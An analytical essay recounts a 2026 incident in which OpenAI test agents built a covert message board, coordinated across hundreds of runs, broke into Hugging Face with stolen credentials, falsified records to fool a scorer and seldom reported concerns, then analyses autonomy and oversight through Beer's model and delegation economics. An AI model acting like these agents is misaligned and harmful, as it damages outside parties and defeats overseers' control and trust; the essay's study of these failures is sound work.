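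The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness can't be used. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

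About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

The agents worked on separate machines but downloaded software from the same internal service, which did not isolate its users from one another. One agent discovered that it could leave text there for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, after concluding that its task was impossible, it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read everything the agents posted over the next five days, at a minute per message.

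An earlier message board had begun in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the same service. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after a crash, which happened to erase the notes. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were communicating again. The research model had been trained while the earlier board existed, so it probably kept the habit of leaving messages even after the board was erased.

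### Coordinators, successors and house rules

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and this successor became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. This suggests that about 360 of the 1,200 agents received such work, although the sample is so small that the true number could be from 200 to 570.

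The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, post VETO to block a plan, or claim ownership of a piece of work. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The agent with the copy looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

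The rules did not always work so well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent. Another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause.

Some conventions spread because they solved a practical problem. When the list of messages grew too long to read easily, an agent created an inbox for replies addressed to it, and others copied the idea. An agent had set up a similar inbox five hours earlier, but nobody had written to it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name, several began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

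### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments on the scoring system needed an agent willing to fail its own task. The successor assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One volunteer tried to delay, but reluctantly agreed after another agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds. Another volunteer still had a very large budget, but its peers persuaded it to end its run early. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

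An invented example shows why an agent might reason like this. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chance of each of 200 other agents by one percentage point. The agent would give up 0.05 expected passes, and the others would gain two. This favours the experiment only if the agent counts the other agents' passes, and nothing in the test rewarded it for those. At least one agent abandoned its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

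OpenAI thinks the habit of helping came from training. It teaches its models to divide work using an official collaboration tool, and they seem to have carried the habit over to agents with unrelated tasks and to a channel that nobody had approved. This explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

### The board and Beer's five functions

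The investigators did not use Beer's model, so matching its functions to the message board is an interpretation and not one of their findings.

| Beer's function | Nearest match on the board | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| System One, operations | Agents working on shared projects | Many had set aside the tasks OpenAI gave them |
| System Two, coordination | Holds, vetoes, owners and inboxes | Agents could ignore them |
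| System Three, control | Coordinators that assigned work | They could persuade but had no budgets to give or withhold |
| System Three Star, audit | Agents repeating one another's experiments | They checked findings more than conduct |
| System Four, intelligence | Research into the scoring system | It started from a false belief |
| System Five, policy | A shared aim of passing the test | Nobody was in a position to change the aim |

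System Two is the closest match to how the agents organised themselves. The inboxes attenuated variety because an agent could read the few messages in its own inbox instead of searching tens of thousands. System Three also fits quite well. The successor amplified its own variety by letting the recipients of its assignments divide them further, which produced something like Beer's levels of recursion.

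System Four failed badly. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed, from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The days of work that followed, including the attack, gained them nothing.

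The group could set limits on particular actions. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But no agent had the job of asking whether the project as a whole should continue, which in Beer's model is a question for System Five.

The organisation was viable only in a loose sense. It could outlast individual agents because they handed on their notes, but it depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators could not establish why. Activity then fell sharply, although a later group found the board and also began signing messages.

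Whether the agents showed cohesion depends on which whole they are judged against. Unlike cancer cells, which stop serving the body, these agents often served a group at their own expense, but that group was not the whole OpenAI had meant them to serve.

### What the agents were after

The agents used leaked credentials and security flaws to enter other organisations' systems. Some also falsified parts of their own records, apparently to deceive the scorer.

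Wijk and colleagues wanted to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, so they had AI systems analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
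| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or past attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because records of past attempts might also have shown how the scorer worked.

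Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access.

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents, fewer than one in 200, that considered reporting their concerns to a person. None did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to report, but none looked for a way. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority.

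### How the people in charge found out

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July crash were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
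| 4–5 July | The service crashed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

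The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to connect them with the attack. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the intruders, locked them out and announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

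The 27 June alert is the most telling because the responders knew which test was involved and that its agents had improvised a message board, but this didn't reach the leaders who later had to decide whether testing could resume. Beer planned alarms for Chile's plants that would go automatically to higher levels of management until somebody fixed the cause. Such an alarm might have reached the leaders, but only if communication between agents also counted as a problem. The responders on 5 July dealt with a security flaw and a crashed service, and if only those faults counted, they had solved the problem.

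### The investigators' limits

OpenAI decided which period the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training in May, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting such investigations.

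Within that period, the investigators' records were fairly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their account did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied.

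This is the problem of overseers that share their workers' faults, and the investigators had little choice but to accept it. It makes the counts of motives and of agents that considered telling a human less certain. The existence of the organisation is more certain, because the investigators read many of the messages themselves. They are also unsure how much the organisation achieved. It reached several goals that they doubt a single agent could have reached, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

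### Missing supervision or a bad goal

One explanation is that OpenAI isolated the agents without supervising them. An agent with an impossible task had no obvious way to report the problem or be excused. The first message was a request for help, and a supervisor could have answered it by ending the run. Nobody did, so the agents themselves built most of the functions Beer assigned to the metasystem. The large share of impossible tasks on the board supports this explanation.

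But the lack of supervision can't be the whole explanation, because tens of thousands of agents worked unsupervised and only about 1,200 joined the board. The agents might also not have used a way to report problems, since the few that considered telling a human made no effort to find one. OpenAI would probably have had to train or instruct them to use it.

The other explanation is that the agents were pursuing a bad goal, which was to get a passing score by any means that worked, and better coordination would only have made them more effective at it. The best evidence for this predates the board. On 8 May, an agent in training could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet, so it tried to break out through the same software service, without help from any other agent. Another training task asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time. The page did not allow this, so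 the agent took control of the computer and changed the time. OpenAI's training rewarded this result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

The test's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail, but many agents treated the warning as one more check to get past. Clearer holds or faster assignments would not have corrected that, and would have removed some of the confusion that slowed the group down.

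The bad goal therefore seems to better explain why agents began to break rules, while the missing supervision explains how so many could keep doing so together for days. In Beer's terms, they needed an audit by somebody outside the group with the power to stop the agents, rather than more of System Two.

Changing the instructions may also help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the software and instructions from its coding product, which tell them to stay within bounds. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level. OpenAI designed this test after the incident and ran it itself. Even if the result holds, a hundredth of 700 is seven, and on 11 July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

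*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticises OpenAI for thinking its problem is mostly prosaic. It has a point about the tone of the company's report and how little the report quotes of the models' reasoning. But the report does discuss what the agents had learned to pursue, and its plans include changes to training as well as stronger barriers.

### What OpenAI has changed

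OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and later removed the shared software service from the environment where the agents had run. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, and had locked away the research model's files. It has since been restricting the internet access of research systems and isolating risky work behind several independent barriers. It also delayed some of its largest training runs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, chief executive Sam Altman said the decision to slow down was not about a single incident, since the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment".

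The changes to supervision are the most relevant to how such an organisation could form. As of late August, OpenAI was extending automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing, aiming to cover every model that can use tools. It was also defining who may order a pause and which behaviours staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It planned to train agents to be less trusting of messages from unverified channels.

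The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. So the agents stop when staff are unsure, whereas on 27 June the test continued. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate knowing what to look for, and a future group of agents might communicate in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

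An hour would have been quick enough to prevent the July break-in, which came more than two days after the first message. But within an hour of that message, one agent had already posted the idea that let the group produce the flag for any task.

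## Whether leaving autonomy to AI units is itself the alignment problem

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents made thousands of decisions that nobody at the company knew about. That was an extreme case, but everyone who oversees many capable units has to accept that the units will make some decisions without the overseer's knowledge. Autonomy and alignment might therefore be the same problem.

An overseer can determine only part of what her units do, such as the 20 per cent in the example of twenty units. Each unit decides the rest by its own policy, which is whatever turns the situations it meets into actions. Alignment is about whether those choices serve what people intend, so asking whether the rest will turn out well is the same as asking whether the units are aligned.

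The claim that leaving autonomy to AI units is itself the alignment problem can mean two things. The weaker version is that more depends on alignment when overseers leave more autonomy to AI units, which is hard to dispute. The stronger version is that leaving autonomy and the alignment problem are identical, so there would be no alignment problem without autonomy, and reducing autonomy would always reduce the problem. Most objections are to the stronger version.

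### Staying in charge on paper

One version of the argument starts with an AI system that wants people to stay in control, reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem, and asks a group of people whenever it is unsure. Four outcomes are possible as the system takes on more work.

| Questions the system asks | What the people can handle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More and more | The same as before | They lose control, though the system wants them to keep it |
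| More and more | Increases just as fast | They keep control by somehow learning to think faster |
| A steady number per hour | The same as before | They keep control of the important decisions |
| None, after a finite amount of guidance | The same as before | The system works from what they have already told it |

Without some change, the first outcome could arrive quickly. An overseer who can answer 480 questions a day and now gets 60 will reach her limit after three doublings. The third outcome would take luck, because the number of important decisions usually grows with the amount of work. The fourth amounts to successful alignment. The guidance it requires might be short if the system's concepts resemble ours, or it might need as much detail as a description of a human brain.

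The first outcome supports the stronger claim less than it seems to. The people have lost control, but the system's goals still match theirs, so its decisions may turn out well. This would be autonomy without misalignment, unless the people also wanted to keep control.

*The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores that exception through a game of chess. An AI plays White, while a person and a second AI play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. Her AI partner makes all the other moves. If she has told it to put winning above all else, it may position the pieces so that the queen can do little, because it expects her moves to be bad. She can still make every move the rules allow, but her moves hardly affect the game.

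In the example of the twenty units, the 20 per cent of decisions left to the overseer may lose value, because the units that make the other 80 per cent also influence what hers can achieve. A coding agent trained to finish quickly might learn, without breaking any rule, to arrange its work so that few changes need her approval.

A reader of the post objected that a perfectly aligned partner would consider the person's wish to play as well as to win. That seems right, since the partner in the story follows an instruction that left out something she cared about. But in practice, nobody is likely to know whether a partner is perfectly aligned, and a small misalignment could matter a great deal if most AI systems tended to sideline people in the same way.

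### What training leaves open

Researchers had described a similar gap inside a single AI system before anyone ran large groups of agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers systems that training has turned into optimisers, which search for actions that score well by some objective of their own. Developers choose the training objective, but the system's own objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Inner alignment means that these two objectives match, and outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the developers intended.

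In their example, developers train an agent on mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that has learned to go to doors gets the same scores as one that has learned to go to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent goes to the red objects. After training, its actions no longer depend on the developers' objective.

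Much as in the argument about autonomy, the developers can direct the agent only in the mazes they have, and in all others it follows its own policy. In Ashby's terms, the training mazes contained a constraint: colour and shape never varied separately, so the scores could not show which goal the agent had learned. A few blue doors would have distinguished the two agents, but somebody would have had to suspect that colour might matter to include them.

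However, the developers could have reviewed every step the agent took in training and found nothing wrong, so their problem wasn't a shortage of capacity. The analysis by Hubinger and colleagues also covers only optimisers, but a unit that merely follows habits can make bad decisions when left alone. Inner alignment is therefore better seen as one explanation of why a unit's own choices go wrong than as another name for its autonomy.

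### Harm without autonomy

A unit with no autonomy can still do harm by following instructions. Suppose a contract requires a firm to keep customer records for seven years, but an overseer sets a simple script to delete every record more than five years old. The script will delete records that the firm has to keep, and all the harm will come from the part of the work that the overseer controlled.

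A defender of the stronger claim could reply that the script made no choices and so can't be misaligned. That is right if alignment is only about a system's own choices, but many researchers use the word more broadly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever the reward function that guides its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. It mentions a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points, and the system found that it could score well by circling around targets and never finishing the race. Both contributed to the failure, since OpenAI chose the reward and the system found a way to exploit it.

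The deleted records also count against the claim on its own definition of alignment, because an agent with the autonomy to look up the contract might have saved them by asking the overseer whether she really meant five years. If autonomy were the whole problem, replacing that agent with the script would have been an improvement.

Another objection is that an agent with more variety can't necessarily do more harm. An agent that writes comments in code chooses among millions of possible wordings, and the worst may confuse somebody for an hour. An agent deciding whether to delete the only copy of a database has two options, or one bit, and could ruin the firm. The first agent has far more autonomy if we measure autonomy in bits, but no sensible overseer would worry about it more than the second.

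The overseer can keep the one dangerous choice for herself and leave the comments to the agents if she can recognise dangerous acts in advance, but some acts are dangerous only in combination. For example, one agent reads a file that contains a password and another opens a connection to an outside server, both of which are routine. The 24,000 choices that fifty agents make in a day form about 288 million pairs, so nobody could check them all, and harmful combinations may involve more than two choices. Overseers should still weigh autonomy by what is at stake, but they often need a lot of variety to find that out.

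### Regulating in advance

The most damaging objection to the stronger claim is that, although Ashby's law limits what an overseer can direct in an hour, people can regulate units long before that hour begins, by training them or giving them standing rules.

A short rule can cover many cases if they have something in common. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, each needing one of four responses. Listing the right response takes 2 bits per situation, or 2,000 bits in all. An overseer who can send 40 bits an hour would need 50 hours to send the list. But if one response suits all but three of the situations, she can state it in 2 bits and then list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits for the situation and 2 bits for the response. The whole policy takes about 38 bits, so she can send it within the hour, and any number of units can follow it from then on.

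Training can do the same thing without a written rule, because developers reward good examples and the system picks up the pattern. Either way, choices that people made months earlier may largely determine the 80 per cent that units settle themselves, so a unit may act without direction in any given hour and still behave much as its developers planned.

But the policy covers only the situations someone thought of. In the 1,001st situation, the unit will apply the usual response, which may be wrong. A more thorough overseer would leave fewer gaps, but the economics of contracts suggests she would always leave some.

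Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do and receive in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that real contracts rarely are. Even a seemingly clear agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

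| Why contracts leave cases out | The parallel in AI | What it might mean for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | Unforeseen side effects | A rule against deleting files doesn't mention overwriting them |
| Covering it would take too much work | Costly design | Nobody writes rules for a database that the team rarely uses |
| Nobody could verify what happened | No known way to train for it | The code should be easy for the next programmer to understand |
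| The parties expect to renegotiate | Developers expect to revise the reward | The overseer sets rough rules for a trial week |
| A court will settle disputes | A third party will fill the gap | The security team decides unclear cases |

They conclude that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The last two rows show that leaving gaps can be sensible, because people will know more later. But a unit that expects its reward to change may withhold information to protect the current one, which is a failure of corrigibility.

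Incomplete contracts work between people because laws and customs fill the gaps. Nobody has to tell a delivery driver not to run over pedestrians to save time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way. Today's language models have read a great deal about human customs, which should help, but a unit also has to care about a custom enough to follow it when it makes its task harder. In July, many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway.

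Given these objections, I think only the weaker claim holds. People try to align AI units mostly in advance, through training and rules, and a unit's autonomy determines how many later decisions depend on whether they succeeded. An overseer can reduce the risk by improving the unit's alignment or by leaving it fewer decisions. How many she should leave it depends on how far its aims differ from hers.

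### How much autonomy is worth leaving

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how a principal should limit the choices of an expert with somewhat different aims. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates his model. In their version, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The expert knows the number but prefers a decision higher by b, the bias. The principal doesn't know the number and can't use payments to change what the expert wants. Her loss is the square of the difference between the decision taken and the right one.

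An AI unit that rents test servers could be such an expert. The right number of servers for a job is somewhere between 0 and 100, and the unit always wants 20 too many, so b is 0.2. Its overseer has three main options:

- She decides alone. Without knowing the job, her best choice is 50 servers every time, which costs 1/12, or 0.083, on average.
- She lets the unit decide. It always takes 20 too many, at a cost of b², or 0.040.
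- She lets the unit decide up to a cap of 1 − b, which here is 80 servers.

The cap should equal the average right decision among the cases where it restricts the unit. A cap of 80 restricts the unit whenever the right number is above 60, and the average of the numbers from 60 to 100 is 80. When the right number is below 60, the unit gets its way and is wrong by b. These cases are a share 1 − 2b of the total, so they contribute b²(1 − 2b) to the average cost. In the remaining cases the unit takes 80, and the error runs from 20 too many to 20 too few, which contributes 2b³/3. The total is

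b² − 4b³/3

for any b up to 0.5. The next table compares this unit with a worse one that wants 40 servers too many. The figures in brackets are the square roots of the costs, as a typical error in servers.

| Who decides | Cost when b = 0.2 | Cost when b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 0.083 (29) | 0.083 (29) |
| Unit, with no limit | 0.040 (20) | 0.160 (40) |
| Unit, up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.029 (17) | 0.075 (27) |

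The first unit is worth using even without a cap, because its bias would do less harm than the overseer's ignorance, but the second is worth using only with a cap. The overseer does better to give a unit unlimited freedom than to decide alone if its bias, b, is below about 0.29. Under the best cap for each, the first unit gets its own way in 60 per cent of cases and the second in 20 per cent. If a unit's bias is 0.5 or more, the overseer should fix the number at 50 herself.

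In Holmström's model, the unit's freedom would do no harm if b were zero, so all the harm from autonomy comes from misalignment, as the weaker claim implies. But it can still be worth giving a clearly misaligned unit some autonomy, and a one-line cap can more than halve the harm it does.

### When the assumptions change

The best limit depends on what decisions are possible. If jobs only ever need 0, 50 or 100 servers, the overseer can offer the first unit only those three numbers. When 50 is right, the unit's aims favour 70, but it takes 50 because that is closer to 70 than 100 is. It chooses correctly every time, although its aims haven't changed. Anesi and Seidmann compare this with a judge who doesn't let a biased jury compromise on a lesser charge. Good behaviour within a well-chosen set of options is therefore weak evidence that a unit is aligned.

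The overseer may also not know how often each kind of job comes up. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case. If she must use a fixed rule, full delegation is best for any bias up to 0.5, and above that she should decide alone. The cap of 1 − b does equally well, since its largest error is also b. So a unit with a bias of 0.4, which isn't worth leaving free in Holmström's average case, is worth leaving free if she cares only about the worst case. Its largest squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 if she always chooses the midpoint.

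She can do slightly better by choosing the rule at random. For a bias of 0.5, one such rule fixes the number at 25 servers a third of the time and otherwise lets the unit choose between 50 and 100, which reduces the worst average loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. For a bias of 0.4, the loss falls from 0.16 to 0.126, but for 0.2 it hardly changes. The best random rules always allow a low default, never allow a range just above it, and sometimes allow a range of higher numbers. A unit that wants only a little more than the default therefore has to choose between the default and far more than it wants. The same rules remain best if she knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is a more realistic assumption for AI units.

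An overseer can do worse by delegating to a better-informed unit. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a principal's payoff from delegating can fall when the agent learns more, though she never loses if she can stop delegating. Anesi and Seidmann similarly found that, for moderate biases, a principal may prefer an agent who can't tell certain situations apart. An overseer might therefore have a good reason not to tell an agent how much of the budget is left.

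The model also applies to stacked oversight. Liang (2013), in *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary*, added a middle overseer who doesn't know the right decision but can narrow the options that the principal allows. Suppose the unit wants 20 servers too many and the middle overseer wants 10 too many. On his own, he would impose no cap below 100, but the principal's cap of 80 still applies, so his bias doesn't add to her loss. If he instead wants 10 too few, he lowers the cap to 60, and her loss rises from 0.029 to 0.040, the same as with no cap. The principal can recover some of this loss by removing options from the middle of the range, so that the overseer has to either allow a high number or lose the top of the range altogether.

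Excessive caution in an AI overseer can therefore do as much harm as having no limit. But in Liang's model, nobody can exceed the principal's cap. That assumption is reasonable if the company's billing system blocks the rental of an 81st server, but it would not be for agents like OpenAI's in July.

### Having to leave more than is worth leaving

An overseer can use Beer's rules to work out how much she must leave to the units because she lacks the capacity to handle it. The amount worth leaving, given what the units want, may be different, and she can work that out from Holmström's model.

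To see how they can conflict, suppose the units make 100 kinds of decision, each with the same costs as renting servers, and the overseer has time to set and enforce caps for only 20 of them. If b is 0.2, the average cost over all 100 kinds is 0.038, less than half the 0.083 it would cost to use no agents and apply one fixed answer to each kind. The overseer is therefore better off using agents, even though she has to leave 80 kinds uncapped.

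With a bias of 0.4, the average loss is 0.143, so she would do much better without the agents. She would need to cap about 90 of the 100 kinds to make the agents worth using. She could instead use them only for the 20 kinds she can cap, but they would improve on a fixed answer by less than 0.01 for each kind, which may not be worth her effort.

A fixed answer isn't always available, either. A firm can rent 50 servers for every job, but it can't expect its software to work if it gives the same answer to every failing test. Somebody or something has to respond to each case. If the overseer can't do this herself and her units are too biased to be trusted with it, no limit on their autonomy will work well. She needs better-aligned units, more capacity, or less ambitious work. The stronger claim comes closest to being true here, because improving the units' alignment may be the only remedy that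 doesn't require hiring more people or giving something up.

The takeover warnings are about a different danger, because even a unit with little bias could gain control of the whole. Holmström's model leaves this out, since the principal sets the limits once and the expert cannot change them.

### Choosing what to delegate

Bias is only one reason a unit's decisions may turn out badly. In Holmström's model the expert knows the right answer, but an AI unit might share its overseer's aims completely and still misread the evidence. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, therefore weigh alignment together with accuracy and reach, meaning the actions open to the agent. Greater reach can change which problems arise, since an agent that can sign contracts will face disputes that an agent limited to drafting them would not.

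A principal willing to delegate any decision at all needs an agent whose values are nearly the same as hers, and she must trust its judgement totally. She can accept much less if she delegates only particular kinds of problem. For example, people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' skill is worth more to them than the fees.

One of their examples involves an agent with poor judgement but no bias. A woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. Somebody will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent says 60 per cent whenever it is going to rain and 40 per cent whenever it isn't. It is so cautious that at 90 cents it would refuse the ticket even when it is going to rain, though anyone who knew its habits would buy. But she never does worse by letting it choose than by relying on her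 own estimate, and at prices between 40 and 60 cents she does better. She can therefore trust it with this kind of bet without trusting its judgement in general.

To decide which tasks are narrow enough, an overseer needs to look at the tasks themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how people or AI agents delegate it. The two that bear most directly on autonomy are verifiability, which is how easily the result can be checked, and reversibility, which is how far it can be undone. The following tasks and arrangements are illustrations.

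| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Repair a failing test: the unit acts, and tests run afterwards | Convert the only copy of a database: the unit practises on a copy first |
| **Hard to check** | Draft a plan for a new product: the unit drafts, and a person judges | Agree a contract with a supplier: a person decides |

They also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator keeps dividing a task until every part has a result that can be verified, and only then assigns the parts. This is often practical for software. It is harder for a long legal contract, whose clauses may be harmful only in combination.

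In the study of human organisations, span of control is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee reliably without becoming too tired. They give no number, but say it depends on how complex and critical the work is. It also depends on the agents, since fifty that rarely need correcting may take less attention than five that often do.

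The most useful part of the proposal for stacked oversight is its warning about obedience. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking. An AI agent has one too, because it generally complies with any request that its safety training doesn't rule out. When agents pass an order down a chain, each can act as an "unthinking router", so a harmful order, or one that has lost part of its meaning on the way, can reach the bottom without anyone having considered it.

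Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question an order, or ask a person, when the order is technically permitted but doesn't fit the context. This requires autonomy because a unit must use its own judgement, so it also depends on the unit's alignment. If each of three agents in a chain independently questions a fifth of bad orders, together they will question about 49 per cent. If all three run on the same AI model and notice the same problems, the figure could be as low as 20 per cent.

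Questions also take up the overseer's time. If fifty agents asked her about one in a hundred of their 24,000 daily choices, she would get 240 questions, and answering them at a minute each would take half her day. At one in fifty, the questions would fill her whole day, and she would have no time to look into choices the agents hadn't thought to ask about.
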